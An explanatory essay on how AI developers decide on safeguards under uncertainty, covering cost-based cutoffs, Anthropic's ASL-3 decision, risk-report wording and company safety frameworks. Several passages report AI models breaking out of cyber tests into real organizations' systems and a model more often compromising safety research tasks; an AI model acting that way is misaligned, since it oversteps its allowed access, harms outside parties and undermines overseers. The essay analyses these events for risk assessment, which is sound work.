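Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not rule this out. Whether such a decision is sensible depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each possible mistake would be.

The safeguards were those of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic's policy at the time required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology and tested Opus 4 alongside a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.

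| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | safe below 0.50, threshold above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | safe below 0.50, threshold above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge | threshold at 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered this ratio within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The uncertainty in the ratio supports that caution. If each group had nine people and their scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the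 95% interval runs from roughly 1.75 to 3.6, which includes 2.8 but not 5.

The other results conflicted. Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on one virology task and scored in the middle range on the other, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. It scored far below the threshold on a test of weapons knowledge, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Outside experts found that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it made critical errors that would have stopped many people.

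Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would treat a model with mixed results as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that when the company was unsure, "we want to bias towards caution".

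Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two more reasons for the protections. The company wanted them ready before a model definitely required them, and wanted to start improving them through use. Both reasons apply even if Opus 4 was harmless, so a false alarm would not have wasted all the work. Anthropic also expected the new classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, to need only moderate extra computing and to block few legitimate requests. It could remove the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the protections as precautionary.

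Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards, although both of its virology scores were in the middle zone and its uplift trial had used an earlier, probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic gave more weight to outside experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to a previous model it had already cleared. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves some chance that Sonnet 4 needed the safeguards, and Anthropic didn't give a number for the chance it would accept.

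### Turning costs into a cutoff

Let p be the probability that a model has reached the threshold. If the company applies the safeguards, its expected loss from a false alarm is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it doesn't, its expected loss from a miss is p × C(miss). Applying the safeguards is the cheaper choice when:

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Solving for p gives the cutoff:

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

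If the two errors are equally bad, the company should act when danger is more likely than not. If missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act when the probability of danger is above 1/101, or about 1%.

C(miss) includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus their cost. If the safeguards would stop only half the harm, C(miss) is about half as large and the cutoff rises to about 2%, so weak safeguards are harder to justify than strong ones that cost the same.

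Doctors have used this rule since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the cutoff as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with B as the harm from a miss and H as the harm from a false alarm. The formula explains why a doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, two cases that *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* compares.

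Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent. A company could make a similar mistake if it defined a dangerous model as one that will lead to a catastrophe, because p would then already include the chance that someone misuses the model, and C(miss) might count it again. In the examples here, a dangerous model is one that has the capability, and C(miss) allows for the chance that nobody uses it to cause harm.

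### How many failures would clear a model

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would solve 35% of the capability tasks and a safe one 5%. Each failure is then 0.65/0.95, or 0.68, times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one. After seven failures and no successes, the chance of danger is:

(0.2 × 0.65^7) / (0.2 × 0.65^7 + 0.8 × 0.95^7) ≈ 1.7%

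With a cutoff of about 1%, the company should still apply the safeguards. It takes nine failures to bring the chance below that, to 0.8%. The company chose its error rates directly in Wald's sequential test, but here the amount of evidence it needs depends on how bad each error would be.

This calculation assumes that the tests draw out the model's full ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that poor elicitation would make a dangerous model fail every task. The probability that a dangerous model fails n tasks in a row is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65^n.

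| Failures in a row | Chance of danger, good elicitation | Chance of danger, 10% risk of poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 6.5% |
| 30 | below 0.001% | 10% |

Nine failures now leave a 4.5% chance of danger, and further failures never bring it below the cutoff. After about ten, more failures raise the chance of danger. Even a safe model should solve one task in 20, so a longer run of failures makes it more likely that something is wrong with the test. If poor elicitation could also make a safe model fail every task, the chance of danger would still never fall below about 4%.

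A single success can therefore be reassuring, because it shows that the elicitation works at least some of the time. The chance of danger is 5.2% after 15 failures and no successes, but only 0.8% after 14 failures and one success.

The company could also improve its elicitation until a total failure is very unlikely. To clear the model after 14 straight failures, it would have to reduce the 10% risk of this to below about 1.7%. It would need good evidence that the risk was that low, such as the model's success on easier tasks that require the same tools and skills.

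### When another task is worth its price

A test is useful only if its result could change the decision, a point that *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes about medical tests. In the example with good elicitation, seven failures leave a 1.7% chance of danger, so the company would apply the safeguards. An eighth failure would lower the chance to 1.2%, still above the cutoff, and a success would raise it. The company would apply the safeguards either way, so the eighth task has no value on its own.

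Two more tasks could change the decision. The model has an 89% chance of failing both, which would lower the chance of danger to 0.8%. If we count the cost of a false alarm as 1, applying the safeguards would then have an expected cost of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for leaving them out. This saving of 0.18 occurs 89% of the time, so the two tasks together are worth about 0.16. If a false alarm costs $10 million, the company should pay up to about $1.6 million for the pair.

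If a company would otherwise apply the safeguards, further testing can at best show that they are unnecessary, so it can't be worth more than the cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards cost $1 million, a $1.9 million trial like the one with 153 novices would not be worth running for this decision alone, even if it gave a perfect answer. It might still be worth running if it informed decisions about several models.

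*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calculates such prices from real data on materials and chemicals. When a simple rule based on benchmark results was used to decide whether materials had a suitable electronic property, 20.3% of the decisions were wrong. Measuring the unclear cases was worthwhile if each measurement cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. In a set of toxicity data, only 1.2% of the decisions were wrong, and the limit was also about 1.2% of the cost of a wrong decision. A measurement is worth roughly the cost of a wrong decision multiplied by the share of decisions it would correct. An AI company finds that share harder to estimate, because it makes few release decisions and rarely learns which ones were wrong.

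**The choice of task** also matters. Kaur shows that a task's value depends on how much better a dangerous model would do on it than a safe one. If a dangerous model would solve a task 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, two failures would lower the chance of danger from 20% to 0.3%. The company could pay four times as much for each of these tasks and still spend less than on nine of the original ones. A task that both models would solve 90% of the time provides no evidence, even if success on it looks impressive.

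*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) considers how to spend a testing budget over several years. In its model, testers judge an AI system by the most dangerous thing they have seen it do, so gaps in the tests make it look safer than it is. The paper recommends dividing the budget between tests close to the current level of danger, which track steady progress, and tests of more severe capabilities, which limit how late testers notice that a system has crossed a threshold.

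### What caution has cost

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

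OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If those models accounted for a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the total would rise by 5%, but OpenAI has not disclosed the share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

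These figures show what precautions can cost, but they don't measure the cost of a false alarm about Astra. OpenAI had a second reason to act. In July, other models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that the model met the threshold, so by its own judgement the stricter controls were not a false alarm.

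Customers bore more of the burden when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that a weaker model answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly ones about science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

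Anthropic had expected this. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many wrongly blocked requests because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reduced redirected biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet rely on it for much of their work.

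Blocked requests are a drawback of the safeguards even when the company is right about the danger. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, so Anthropic doesn't regard the restrictions as a false alarm. Its improvements to the safeguards still affect later decisions. If blocked requests were the only harm from a false alarm, reducing them by 85% without weakening the protection would lower a 1% cutoff to about 0.15%. In the example with good elicitation, the company would then need 14 failures instead of nine before leaving out the safeguards.

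Companies can also choose between safeguards of different strengths. Suppose a broad classifier costs 1 unit and prevents 95% of the harm from a dangerous model, while a narrow one costs 0.15 units and prevents 80%. Without safeguards, the model would cause an expected harm of 100 units.

| Choice | Expected cost | Best when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 100p | below 0.2% |
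| Narrow classifier | 0.15 + 20p | 0.2% to 5.7% |
| Broad classifier | 1 + 5p | above 5.7% |

The narrow classifier is the best choice across a wide range of estimates of how likely the danger is, because it prevents most of the harm with little downside. Opus 4 had safeguards of this kind, which blocked a narrow range of weapons information. The broad classifier makes sense only when the danger is more likely or when a precise alternative isn't ready, as with Fable 5 at its release.

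### Objections to the rule

**The harm from each error is a guess.** Anthropic writes in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it can't estimate the risk from solid real-world statistics or make confident statements about the expected damage. It therefore relies on a mostly qualitative standard, which requires significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm.

But to weigh the two errors, a company only needs to know how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a rough estimate is often enough. If the chance of danger is 20%, the company should act whenever a miss is more than four times as bad. The next table shows how the required evidence changes with this ratio in the example with good elicitation.

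| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Cutoff | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 3 |
| 100 times | 1% | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 15 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 21 |

If a miss were ten times as harmful, the test would need only about six more tasks. A wrong guess about the harm from each error can therefore matter less than a small doubt about whether the test elicited the model's full ability, because that doubt remains however many tasks the model fails.

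A company that refuses to state a ratio still implies one by its choices. If it releases a model without safeguards when it sees a 5% chance of danger, it is treating a miss as less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic also rejects measures whose costs are disproportionate to their benefits, which it can't judge without roughly comparing the two. Stating the ratio would let others challenge it.

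**Extreme harms can justify any precaution.** Kaplan compared an engineered pandemic with COVID, which killed millions of people. If a company treats a miss as a million times as bad as a false alarm, it would require safeguards whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds about one in a million. No realistic set of tests could show that the chance is lower than that, so every model would need safeguards, however weak the model.

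Part of the answer is that C(miss) is an expected loss, not the worst possible one. A catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause it, gets past the other obstacles and succeeds. Suppose the worst outcome would be a million times as bad as a false alarm, but a dangerous model without safeguards has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to it. C(miss) is then 100 times the loss from a false alarm, and the cutoff is back at 1%. But nobody can measure that 1 in 10,000 chance. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 article on biological risk that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

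Precautions can also do a lot of harm. Keeping a capable model from biologists could delay new medicines, and that loss grows as models improve. When the harm from taking precautions and the harm from going without them are both large and uncertain, it is better to choose precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. The argument for the safeguards on Opus 4 is therefore much stronger than the argument for withholding a model indefinitely.

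**The company bears the full cost of a false alarm but only a small share of the cost of a miss.** Suppose a miss costs society 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the company bears 2% of the cost of a miss and all of the cost of a false alarm. A miss then costs the company twice as much as a false alarm, so its cutoff for adding safeguards is a 33% chance of danger. In the example, the chance of danger starts at 20%, so a company that considered only its own costs would release the model without safeguards and without running any tests.

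Some false alarms also harm the public, as the blocked biology requests show, and a company would lose money from some misses through lawsuits and lost customers. But the company would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic. Perrigo noted that when Anthropic released Opus 4, breaking its policy carried no external penalty except possible damage to its reputation. Anthropic also judged its own compliance. It argued that the policy gave it a commercial reason to prepare safeguards early, since otherwise it might have to hold back a model and lose customers. That reason holds only if the company expects to keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive.

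Bova and colleagues note that competition can stop companies from acting even on good test results. A company loses more by pausing when its rivals continue. Shortly before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to slow down.

A regulator, rather than the company, could set the standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is concerned with how often a trial would lead it to approve a drug that doesn't work. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that developers often adjust their Bayesian cutoffs to keep this error rate low. Critics object that the adjustment can make the cutoffs too strict, so that more of the drugs that work fail their trials. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance allows developers to justify the cutoffs for some trials in other ways if the agency agrees.

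A strict standard for AI models would involve the same trade-off. In the example with good elicitation, requiring nine straight failures would clear only 2% of dangerous models, but it would impose safeguards on 37% of safe ones. To judge whether the standard is justified, a regulator would have to compare the burden of those false alarms with the harm from the misses it prevents.

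## Putting uncertainty into words: system cards and risk reports

To weigh a miss against a false alarm, a company needs a probability that its model is dangerous. Companies mostly publish words instead, which readers can find hard to convert into probabilities. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts in ways that a reasonable person who understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

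### How "very low" became "low"

The estimate appears in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all the company's models together. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". In April, after building Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The evidence that preceded the August rating came from cyber tests that went wrong. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it found, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test and affected real people and organizations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according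 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% interval is 11% to 35%, but it applies only to similar tests, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards.

Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Becoming less certain is a sound reason to raise a rating, because doubt about a safety argument increases the estimated risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the arguments are right and 4% if they are wrong. A company that is 98% sure of them should put the overall chance at about 0.2%, and one that is 80% sure should put it at about 0.9%.

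The incidents also gave Anthropic a reason to be less sure. Mowshowitz points out that the company's case for low risk depends on noticing when models misbehave, yet it found its own three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

The February and August ratings cover slightly different risks. February's sabotage category included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August category excludes honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz. Leaving them out should have lowered the risk, if anything, so the real increase may be larger than the change of wording suggests.

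Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported "very low". Anthropic also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to cover only misalignment that arises on its own. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium" for the total risk, but knows of no strict definition of these terms, so neither side can show that the other is wrong.

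Anthropic was more specific about how bad the harm would be. In its February report, it gave the example of an effect that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. The report's table of ratings has no numbers for how likely such an effect is.

### What readers take the words to mean

In a 2014 paper, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpreted the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When each term appeared with its numerical range, their answers were closer to the definitions and they distinguished the terms better.

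Where the numerical range appears matters too. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested how 924 people interpreted the probability terms used by US intelligence agencies. Readers' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time on average without definitions, and 66% when the range followed the term in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that appeared when readers hovered over the term, brought no substantial improvement.

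The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as 0% to 10%, while the intelligence agencies define it as 5% to 20%. In the August report, Anthropic considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent the resulting catastrophic harm. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the company fails to prevent the harm is up to 4% on the IPCC's scale and 2% to 8% on the agencies'. Anthropic presumably means something much smaller, since few people would describe an 8% chance of catastrophic harm as low risk.

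Neither scale would work unchanged in a risk report. The agencies' lowest term covers 1% to 5%, and the IPCC's covers everything below 1%. For a catastrophe, the difference between 1% and 0.01% can determine which precautions are worthwhile. A company would need several terms below 1%, with the range printed beside each term every time it appears. The experiments tested general readers on other subjects, so specialists may interpret risk reports more consistently, but they would still need the terms to be defined.

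### Different phrases for similar doubts

Companies describe their doubts about capability in equally vague terms. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, its upper biological threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Only the first phrase makes a comparison, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic was more confident about Mythos 5.1.

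The passages Mowshowitz quotes about Mythos 5.2 describe faults such as "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". They give Anthropic's reasons for thinking the model falls short, but not how sure Anthropic is.

OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. That statement would be true whether the chance was 2% or 60%. Anthropic wrote of "some uncertainty" while finding that its model was below the threshold, whereas OpenAI wrote "cannot rule out" and applied stricter controls. A company that saw a 15% chance that its model had reached a threshold could honestly use either phrase. If the cutoff for applying safeguards were a 1% chance, a 15% chance would justify them whichever phrase the company chose.

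A sentence about Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, is more useful. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. This tells readers how Anthropic's confidence has changed and why, and that harder tests could restore it.

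### What readers can check

Recent system cards differ in how much of a result an outsider can recalculate.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of tests | questions counted for all four High biology tests | people or teams counted for all three human exercises |
| Origin of thresholds | experts' scores, a consensus score and experts' opinions | human scores for the virology questions and the RNA test |
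| Elicitation | refusals counted two ways; some helpful-only results | time and token limits for the RNA test; no direct comparison of the helpful-only and final models |
| Faulty tests | final scores of two retired tests | errors in earlier tool calls and their small effect |
| Missing details | number of hardened cyber targets tried | chemists' scores, how they were assigned, what graders knew |

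Anyone who knows the number of questions can calculate an approximate interval for OpenAI's biology scores, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate one for the "significant uplift" among its chemists.

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers assessed the documents but did not test the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The researchers found similar practices across the industry. They credit Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about test answers that had leaked into training data, but note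 that it has stopped publishing some details.

They also object to the card's emphasis. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result, but the researchers think the company gave it little prominence under a reassuring headline. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Simula's own summary gives the sevenfold increase without the two rates. It should include them, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would mean something very different from a rise from 10% to 70%.

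Readers rarely learn about **disagreement inside the company**. For the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the section on misalignment. According to The Next Web, the model described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, but without its review, readers might not have learned of the dispute. Readers still don't know how many people disagreed or what probabilities those people had in mind.

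**Outside reviews** can judge the evidence for a conclusion separately from the conclusion itself. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because models had saturated most of the task-based tests. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff and all had agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

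METR later had access to much more internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a possibility that the word "low" alone does not convey.

Reviewers also need to disclose how free they were to criticize. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the reviewers' work. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the work.

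### One result, rewritten

In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. On its own, this sounds alarming, yet Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2. A fuller statement could read:

> Anthropic treats Mythos 5.2 as below the CB-2 threshold, which it would reach if it could stand in for scarce biology experts, and sees a 5% to 15% chance that this is wrong. Sixteen people used the model on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen (81%, 95% interval 57% to 93%) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but this is their opinion, not a measured effect. The interval assumes that the 16 answers are independent and that other experts would respond similarly. Graders have so far given no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and two plans scoring 6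 or more would reverse the decision. We don't know how well the graders can recognize a plan that would work, or whether fixing the software problems that teams reported would improve the plans.

The probability and the final sentence are invented. The final sentence supplies the trigger that Mowshowitz found missing from the real card. Even a 5% chance of being wrong is above a 1% cutoff, so if the company published the invented probability, it would have to explain why it used a higher cutoff or why its existing safeguards were enough.

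The participants worked in teams, so their 16 answers may contain less information than 16 independent ones. If they contained only as much as eight independent answers, the interval would widen to 47% to 96%.

Anthropic has named a trigger elsewhere. In its CoBench test, models try to find the causes of past technical problems at the company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic would expect a model that could replace its research staff to score about 85%, while Model 2 scored 62.8%. Readers can see how far Model 2 is below that score, and can object if Anthropic later changes the 85% figure.

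### Whether judgements should have numbers

Anthropic's February report shows why a company might describe risk in words rather than numbers. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". At the time, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges.

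Anthropic later used another model to search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic has still changed its rating for February to "low", because the original assessment had not considered these platforms.

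If Anthropic had published a figure of 0.1% in February, that figure would have left out the same platforms and looked more scientific. A confidence interval based on test scores wouldn't have covered the mistake either. For automated research, Anthropic writes that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood, and a single figure would hide that.

A company can publish each person's risk estimate to show where its staff disagree. Suppose five senior staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 1.1%, mostly because of the 5% estimate. If the company requires stronger safeguards above 1%, it would strengthen them if it used the average but not if it used the median. Calling the risk "low" would hide this disagreement, while publishing all five estimates would show readers that the decision depends on whether the most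 worried person is right.

Numbers also let readers check a company's judgement over time. Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to check this way, but a company can also forecast smaller events. After finding the gap on its contractor platforms, Anthropic wrote that it saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It expects to issue a Risk Report every three to six months, and in each one it could publish the probability that it will discover another such gap before the next. After several reports, readers could compare the forecasts with the number of gaps Anthropic had found.

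## How the companies' frameworks handle doubtful results

A company can decide before a test what it will do if the result is unclear. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this in part, but all three leave most doubtful cases to the judgement of senior staff. Twelve developers had such frameworks when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
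|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company show danger or safety? | Varies by threshold; it must explain the overall risk | Neither; an advisory group weighs the evidence | Mostly danger; a model below every threshold is acceptable |
| If it can't rule out a threshold | No general rule | It starts work on safeguards if the model seems likely to cross | It investigates once a model reaches an alert threshold |
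| Safety margin | None specified | None specified | A "safety buffer" of unstated size |
| Elicitation | No specific methods | Strongest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds | Scaffolds and computing suited to the threat |
| Repeat testing | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis for much stronger models | Any release that could plausibly reach a new threshold | New frontier models, and later versions with large enough gains |
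| Error rates or intervals | None required | None required | None required |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who reviews | The board and a trust; outsiders in some cases | A board committee; outsiders if the company chooses | Internal bodies; outsiders where appropriate |

### Who has to prove what

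Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels for severe harm and tracked capability levels for significant but less severe harm. Google may release a model if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of these levels. The framework doesn't specify how strong that indication must be, so reviewers could disagree about whether seven failures on seven hard tasks are enough.

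One of Google's tracked levels, which covers stealth and awareness of being watched, works the other way. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Suppose Google saw a 15% chance that a model had this ability and a 15% chance that it could greatly assist cyberattacks. Google would have to treat the model as having reached the stealth level, but could still treat it as below the cyber level.

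Anthropic also mixes the two approaches. Its threshold for misaligned models applies once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage with lasting, catastrophic effects, but its threshold for automated research applies only once Anthropic determines that a model has met it. Both choices can be sensible, because some safeguards cost much more than others. But neither company gives a probability for "plausible" or "cannot rule out", so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a threshold applies.

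### OpenAI's tests and its advisory group

OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with indicative thresholds that the company sets in advance. Deep dives are slower investigations, such as laboratory trials or work with outside experts, that check what the automated tests seem to show.

Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the model doesn't pass the indicative threshold on any automated test, the group may clear it without further work. The framework has no rule for a model that passes some thresholds and not others, as GPT-6 Astra did in biology. The group then relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

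Judgement helps when a test turns out to be flawed. OpenAI found that one of its biology tests had leaked the number of correct answers, and a fixed formula would have still included it. The drawback is that the group sees the scores before deciding how much weight to give each one. OpenAI could keep most of the benefit by writing down a default rule before testing, such as acting when two of four tests are above their thresholds, and publishing its reasons whenever the group departs from it.

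The group also has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms. The chief executive or a chosen delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which does the assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

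OpenAI comes closest of the three to mentioning error rates. It wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. OpenAI sets no target for either, and a target for precision would be hard to use. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If 20% of models are dangerous, its precision is:

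(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If only 5% of models are dangerous, the same test has a precision of 32%. Recall doesn't depend on how common dangerous models are, but measuring it requires models already known to be dangerous, and companies have very few.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework doesn't discuss the capability tests in detail or specify the response to Critical models. The second omission became important in August 2026, when OpenAI had a model that might be Critical.

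### Safety margins without numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous level of capability. The unit was effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in efficiency. If a company retests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer keeps a model below the dangerous level until the next test, with a factor of 1.5 to spare.

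Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it couldn't predict capabilities precisely enough to justify one. In the same update, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. Some tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

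Removing a number that nobody could measure was reasonable. The new text required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results, so the company at least still had to consider the question. Version 3.4 does not require these estimates.

Google still has a buffer in principle. Its alert thresholds should warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The framework gives no formula, but the size of the buffer follows from the speed of progress. AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. With six months between assessments, a model's horizon would grow by:

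2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 times

If Google considered a 40-hour horizon critical, it would have to set the alert threshold at about 17 hours. AISI also found that testing with a small token budget could understate the horizon by a factor of seven. A company that tested with such a budget would need to lower the threshold to about 2.4 hours.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and draws up a response plan, which may include moving the threshold if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold makes sense if it was badly placed. But this option also lets Google change a threshold after seeing the score, and the framework doesn't require outside approval.

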